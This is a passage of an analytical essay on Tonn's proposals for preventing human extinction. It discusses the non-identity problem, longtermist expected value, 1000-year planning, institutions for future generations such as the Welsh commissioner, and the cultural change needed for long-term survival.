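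Kent's reply works for a single experiment, which scientists can postpone, but less well for activities that reduce one danger while creating another. Vaccine research, for example, might add a one in a billion chance of extinction through a laboratory accident but remove a one in a million chance of extinction from natural or deliberate pandemics. A ban on any new risk above 10⁻²⁰ would stop this research and leave humanity in more danger. Tonn's standard would need to apply to the overall risk, which is the hardest to measure.

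### People who would never exist

The best-known philosophical objection to duties towards distant generations comes from Derek Parfit, whose work Tonn cited in 2018. Large policies affect when people meet and have children, and therefore which people exist after a few generations. Parfit imagined a community that chooses the riskier of two energy policies and buries nuclear waste. Centuries later, an earthquake releases radiation that kills thousands. Under the safer policy, these people would never have been born. If their lives were worth living, the community did not make them worse off, so it is hard to say whom it wronged. This is a problem for an ethic of doing no harm, because harming people usually means making them worse off than they would otherwise have been.

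One reply is that outcomes can be better or worse even if they contain different people. A future in which people live long, healthy lives is better than one in which others die young from radiation. Another reply is that whoever lives near the waste will have good reason to object to the policy, and the community can know this without knowing who those people will be. Public bodies already reason this way. The British guidelines that Kent used require operators to protect people living at any future time at least as well as those alive today. Either reply could support Tonn's view that we have a duty to leave sustainable societies to future generations.

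Extinction is a harder case because it would leave nobody to object. One can still say that a world with people is better than one without them, but some philosophers deny that adding happy people makes the world better. Kent's test is whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone. Those who answer no will see little reason for a special limit on extinction risk.

Tonn's criterion of unfinished business may offer a way around the problem. In *Unfinished Business*, Knutzen (2023) lists Tonn's 2009 paper among the works that suggest this idea and develops his own version. He argues that extinction would be bad partly because it would cut short valuable projects that take many generations. His main example is science, in which people can get closer over time to the goal of understanding nature systematically. The value of science does not depend on how many happy people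 there will be.

Knutzen also argues that justice gives people reason to make their institutions fair if the human story continues, but no reason to continue it. If he is right, the duty to leave sustainable societies cannot by itself support the duty to prevent extinction. Unfinished business could support it, but only until that business is done, for example once people had understood nature as well as they could. Tonn, however, describes the obligations he proposes as perpetual.

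### Duties and expected value

Longtermists, who give great moral weight to the lives and achievements of future generations, usually argue from expected value, the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, argues that on many theories of value even small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value. Using Kent's figure of 10¹⁷ future lives, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a billion would save an expected 100 million lives.

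Tonn would often support the same policies as longtermists, but he asks what risk a generation may permit, while a longtermist asks how much good each further reduction would do. At today's level of risk, a longtermist could demand far more than a modest duty would require, but at very low levels Tonn demands more. A risk of 10⁻²⁰ to 10¹⁷ lives is an expected loss of one thousandth of a life, so a longtermist who accepted Kent's figure would stop spending on safety well before reaching Tonn's limit. Settling other planets could change this result by making the future population much larger.

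Expected value gives people a way to choose between projects when money is short. The obligations Tonn is known to propose don't provide one, because nothing public shows how he would weigh one obligation against another. But these obligations don't depend on guesses about the size of the future population, or on the disputed view that more happy people make the world better.

The longtermist calculation also depends on what later generations do. In a simple model by Ord, every century has the same value and the same risk of extinction. If that risk is one in six, humanity can expect about five more centuries. Removing the risk for the present century alone would add one century, but reducing it to one in 600 in every century would raise the total to about 600. Most of the benefit comes from keeping the risk low permanently, which no generation can do for its successors. An expected-value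 argument for safety may therefore need something like Tonn's perpetual obligations.

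## Planning, institutions and cultural change for long-term survival

A society that accepts a duty to prevent extinction must still decide how much to give up for it and who should make that decision. Tonn addresses these questions in chapters seven to nine, and his articles contain some of his earlier answers.

### Deciding how much to do

Tonn and Stiefel published a framework for such decisions in 2014, though Tonn may have changed it for the book's seventh chapter. They asked what society should do if the estimated risk of extinction exceeded the acceptable limit. Their answer depends on the pattern of lower and upper probabilities over 1,000 years and on how people understand their obligations to future generations. They linked three perspectives on these obligations, "no regrets", "fairness" and "maintain options", to their six levels of action, which run from doing nothing (Level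 I) to organising the whole economy around reducing the risk (Level VI).

Two invented examples show why a range can guide action better than a single figure. Suppose assessors put the probability of extinction over 1,000 years at 30 to 40 per cent in one case and 1 to 70 per cent in the other. The midpoint is about 35 per cent in both. With the narrow range, people know roughly how much danger they face and could justify large sacrifices to reduce it. If they had only the wide range, they wouldn't know whether extinction was unlikely or probable, so they would have good reason to spend money on finding out, unless the delay was itself dangerous.

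Tonn's limit of 10⁻²⁰ would not help people choose between Level II and Level VI. They would have to consider the size of the risk and the cost and likely effect of each action. Level VI could also be hard to sustain, because countries have kept up war economies for several years but an extinction risk could last for centuries.

### Planning for a thousand years

In 2007 Tonn proposed "integrated 1000-year planning" as the foundation of policy for the distant future. He chose a millennium partly because harm that looks small over a decade can become total over a thousand years. If loggers cleared 0.5 per cent of the remaining rainforest each year, 95 per cent would be left after ten years but less than 1 per cent after 1,000. Tonn made the same point about oil supplies and the rising sea, which could eventually cover large parts of Bangladesh.

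He also thought a longer horizon would make difficult projects look worth starting. His example was defence against asteroids, which he did not expect to be possible soon. NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid only 15 years later. The work was evidently worth starting, but the example also shows how hard it is to judge what will be possible even two decades ahead.

The plans would have 14 components. Many concern natural systems and resources, including biodiversity, land, oceans, fresh water, clean energy, greenhouse gases and hazardous waste. Others cover population growth, the location of settlements, threats from space, preventing mass deaths and preserving scientific knowledge. Tonn wanted planners to link all the components. A plan to replace oil with fuel crops, for example, might reduce emissions but take land from forests and water from farms. Towns and regions would still make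 their own plans for schools, farming and transport, in line with the global ones.

National governments would have to follow the plans, and Tonn thought it unacceptable for a new government to reverse long-term policies. This restriction would protect forests from a single bad election, but it could also lock in mistakes, since nobody in 1026 could have planned for electricity or antibiotics. A thousand-year plan would be easier to defend if it set a few lasting goals, such as keeping the forests, and let each generation change how to meet them.

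Tonn thought it "very conceivable" that at least 20 per cent of the US workforce, about 30 million people at the time, could work directly on futures sustainability if the country took it seriously. They would work in fields such as energy, carbon management and space defence. He also expected new technology to let people produce more of their own food, energy and goods at home. They would buy less and spend fewer hours in paid work, so gross national product would fall even if life improved.

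Tonn thought it absurd to aim for economic growth over hundreds or thousands of years. An economy that grew by 2 per cent a year would be about 400 million times larger after 1,000 years. Such an increase is hard to imagine for any kind of output, even better software or medical care, which can add to growth without requiring more materials.

The weakest part of this plan is its funding. Governments raise much of their money by taxing wages and sales, and both would shrink just as the state needed to support millions more researchers and engineers. Tonn recognised that governments would need new sources of revenue and that pension systems might break down, but he left these problems for a future form of economics to solve.

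### Governments as experiments

Tonn also argued in 2007 that nobody knows how best to organise politics for the distant future. He therefore wanted the world to treat every national government as an experiment rather than a sovereign power, and to replace those that failed. He criticised Western attempts to spread one form of democracy everywhere, because if all countries had the same system, nobody could learn whether another was better.

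Tonn calculated how long it would take to test political systems thoroughly. Trying 100 systems 100 times each would require 10,000 experiments. The world has about 200 countries, so it could run 200 experiments at once and finish in 50 rounds. If each round lasted 300 years, the programme would take 15,000 years. Tonn thought humanity had at most 1,000 years to become sustainable, and concluded that it should start testing new models immediately.

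Only three full rounds, or 600 experiments, would fit into 1,000 years. That is enough to test six systems 100 times each, or 100 systems six times each. Some failures would become obvious well before 300 years, which would free countries for new trials. But the results would be hard to interpret, because countries differ in wealth and geography, fight one another and copy each other's laws.

Tonn's comparison of political learning to evolution also raises a moral problem. Evolution eliminates unsuccessful designs without regard for the individuals who carry them, and a failed political experiment could mean generations of poverty or war for the people living in it. Tonn denied that a government's acceptance by its people was enough to justify its survival, but he named no body that would judge governments or remove them. Any body able to do so would be extremely powerful, and its failure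 could be worse than that of any national government.

Some countries, regions and local communities are already trying a gentler kind of experiment by creating dedicated institutions for future generations. Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations*, a report for the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA, found that the countries with such institutions tend to be small or young democracies. Five traditional kingdoms in Cameroon, with 60,000 to 80,000 people in total, have commissions for future generations. Other places can copy what works without overthrowing their governments. However, these experiments only add to existing political systems, whereas Tonn also wanted to try entirely new ones.

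### Courts and lasting organisations

The Court of Generations that Tonn proposed in 1991 would have been an addition of this kind. In 2007 he cited it as an example of a major change to an existing political system that the world could test. As an amendment to the US Constitution, it would normally have needed the support of two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states. The court would therefore have been very hard to establish or abolish.

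*Future Generations Litigation and Transformative Changes in Environmental Governance* reports a sharp rise over the last five years in lawsuits based on arguments about fairness between generations. Before that, national courts had dealt with legal provisions on future generations only haphazardly. The rise in lawsuits weakens the case for a special court but does not remove it, because ordinary judges must wait for somebody to sue and need a law they can apply.

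The title of the book's eighth chapter suggests institutions that act on threats in advance and institutions that last indefinitely, but public descriptions of the book do not explain how either kind would work. Perpetual obligations require lasting organisations because each generation has to pass on knowledge and unfinished work to the next.

In *Deep-time organizations*, Hanusch and Biermann (2020) compared some of the world's oldest organisations, including Sweden's central bank, the University of Al Quaraouiyine in Morocco and the Imperial House of Japan. They derived 12 initial design principles for bodies that deal with long-term environmental problems, but said the principles needed support from further research. A study of survivors cannot show whether organisations that disappeared had the same features. An organisation can also last for centuries by abandoning its original purpose,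 so survival does not necessarily mean success.

### Who declares a time of great peril?

According to the publisher's summary, Tonn argues that policy for the future must take precedence "in times of great peril". This is plausible in an obvious emergency. If astronomers found a large asteroid that would hit the Earth in 20 years, few voters would object to a government that put stopping it before building roads. But most extinction risks have no date, and experts disagree about their size.

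The limit Tonn proposed in 2009 could not be the trigger, because the peril would then be permanent. People would instead have to decide when a danger was great enough. Ministers with this power might use it to silence opponents or postpone elections. Independent experts would have less to gain from abusing it, but voters could not dismiss them.

Constitutions often deal with this problem by dividing emergency powers and limiting how long they last. In South Africa, a state of emergency ends after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. Each extension can last no more than three months, and every extension after the first needs the votes of 60 per cent of the members. A law on great peril could similarly require scientists to report the danger, parliament to declare it and courts to review the measures, while elections continued. But these rules are meant for short crises. If the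 danger lasted a century, parliament would have to renew the declaration about 400 times, and members might well lose interest long before then.

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that giving a tiny minority special influence over the fate of humanity is highly risky. They criticise a "techno-utopian" school of existential risk research rather than Tonn, but their objection applies to his proposal too, however careful its procedure. Policies against extinction require trade-offs between different people's interests, and expertise about asteroids or viruses does not entitle anyone to decide those trade-offs. Cremer and Kemp add that every moral theory sometimes recommends things that seem wrong, which is a reason to ask a wide range of people which risks are worth taking.

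Tonn's goal of transcending oblivion illustrates the problem. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would see it as a catastrophe if humanity lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress. An institution that shared Tonn's goal might take money from living people to prevent that future, because in it humanity would never leave the Earth.

Supporters of institutions for the future can reply that ordinary democracy also excludes people. Under the "all-affected principle", everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, but future people cannot vote. *Representing Future Generations* (2025) argues for including them in the demos, the group entitled to take part in political decisions, and letting proxies represent them. In *Constitutions, Democratic Self-Determination and the Institutional Empowerment of Future Generations*, Rose (2016) adds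 that people today will affect future generations whatever they do. He therefore thinks future generations cannot have full self-determination, and recommends a "reflective paternalism" in which institutions bring future people's interests into today's decisions.

This is a good reason to give future people a voice, but not to let their representatives overrule the living. The representatives can only guess what people will want centuries from now, and those people will disagree with one another. In *Four Branches Model of Government*, Tremmel (2021) argues that offices for future generations should be able to initiate laws, but not to delay or prevent them. For instance, such an office could make parliament consider a bill on pandemic safety, but elected members could still reject it.

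The book's claim is easiest to defend if precedence works the same way, so that in times of peril parliament must vote on measures for the future before other business. It is much harder to defend if the measures take effect without a vote.

### What existing bodies have achieved

Israel and Hungary each created an office for future generations with strong powers, such as suspending decisions and taking legal action. Critics saw the offices as too intrusive. Averchenkova and colleagues report that Israel's office was gone by 2005 and Hungary's by 2011, although Hungary has since had a deputy commissioner within its human rights institution. The cases show that an institution meant to outlast governments may not survive the next government, though two cases cannot prove that strong powers lead to abolition.

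Most of the remaining bodies can only give advice. A 2024 review by Rose, cited by Averchenkova and colleagues, found just one working representative of future generations with hard powers, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales. Even these powers are modest: the commissioner, whose office dates from a 2015 law, can review the work of public bodies and make recommendations, and the bodies must explain publicly if they do not follow them. One person closely involved admitted that the commissioner "doesn't have the power to stop things from happening". The commissioner cannot veto a decision or challenge it in court.

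The office has nevertheless had some influence. In 2019 the Welsh government abandoned a £1.4 billion plan for 22.5 kilometres of motorway around Newport. The commissioner had argued that the road was incompatible with the 2015 law, and the first minister confirmed that the law had been instrumental in the decision. Wales later stopped treating new roads as the default solution to transport problems. Averchenkova and colleagues acknowledge that the law's effect is difficult to separate from other causes. Some of their evidence comes from anonymous interviews with people who know the office well and may judge it kindly. One interviewee said the office's impact took at least eight years, or about two electoral terms, to become measurable.

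The Welsh office has mostly dealt with matters such as transport, housing, schools and food. Its record is therefore weak evidence of whether a similar body could reduce the risk of nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, which would require cooperation between states. The first commissioner's annual budget was £1.8 million at most, far too little for anything like Tonn's 1000-year plans.

Wales offers some support for Tonn's view that institutions need public backing. The government held a national conversation before passing the law, and interviewees thought this made the law harder to reverse. The protection for such bodies that they named most often was support from several political parties. Public opinion may be less of an obstacle than Tonn fears, since a survey in Brazil, India, Italy, Nigeria, Sweden and the United States found more than 75 per cent support for institutions of this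 kind. However, supporting an institution in a survey requires no sacrifice, and people may feel differently when it opposes a road they want.

### The socio-cultural singularity

In the ninth chapter, Tonn calls modern economics a major barrier to thinking about the future. He describes nationality, wealth and religion as important parts of most people's identity, and argues that cultural diversity could flourish more easily if people could change their identities in a healthy way. He recognises that this could be hard on their mental well-being and offers an approach to help them cope. He also proposes a set of "Transformative Scenarios" that humanity could use to anticipate and shape the change.

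In the 2007 paper, Tonn wanted people to develop "universal belongingness", a feeling of being part of a process that includes all past, present and future life from Earth. He thought this would make them more willing to accept duties to the distant future and could improve their psychological health. He considered loyalty to smaller groups too deeply rooted in human evolution for this feeling to replace it, so he wanted many more cultures and subcultures, and hoped that people free to create new ones would become less attached to any single identity.

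This hope is speculative. People who fear for their culture may defend it more fiercely when others tell them that identities should be fluid. Tonn also wanted every person on Earth to share values related to futures sustainability, but some free cultures, such as religious groups who believe God will decide when the world ends, will reject those values. Most policies need only majority support, but universal agreement would matter more for dangers that a small group could create by itself, such as an engineered virus.

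Tonn doubted that humanity could become more futures-oriented unless people lived much longer. He asked almost 600 survey respondents how many years ahead they thought of when somebody said that people should be more concerned about the future. The median answer was ten years. He concluded that people rarely consider a future they will not take part in, and suggested that the human lifespan may need to reach at least 150 to 200 years.

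The survey is weak evidence for this remedy. Most adults can expect to live much longer than another ten years, so short lives do not explain why they look no further ahead. Someone who expected to live 200 years might still think mainly about the next decade. Long-lived people would have a stronger personal interest in preventing disasters in the next century, but not in the eight centuries after that.

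In 2025 Tonn and Tonn suggested a much simpler change, which was to talk about children, grandchildren and later descendants instead of abstract future generations. They also wanted futurists to learn from how doctors protect life "one patient at a time". A doctor might discuss what patients should give up now to stay healthy in old age, and a futurist could use this as a metaphor for what humanity should give up as it "ages". They proposed exploring whether medical ethics courses could cover extinction and whether training for futurists could include the medical principle of doing no harm. They admitted these ideas needed much more thought.

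A hospital in the Netherlands gives their proposal some support. Amsterdam University Medical Center has its own Future Generations Commissioner, and an interviewee told Averchenkova and colleagues that asking people what they would wish for their children worked better than talking about future generations. But doctors may be harder to recruit than Tonn and Tonn hope. Some hospital staff were sceptical at first because they had trained to treat disease and did not see prevention, let alone the health of people not yet born, as the hospital's job.

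Over Tonn's horizon of 1,000 years, caring about one's own descendants is close to caring about everyone, because family lines merge. With 30-year generations, a person born 1,000 years from now will have about 33 generations of ancestors going back to today. The earliest of these generations has 2³³, or about 8.6 billion, places in the family tree, which is more than the number of people now alive. Many ancestors will fill more than one place, but anyone today who still has descendants by then will probably share them with a large part of humanity. The idea may appeal less to people without children, and concern for descendants might seem to fade after a few generations.
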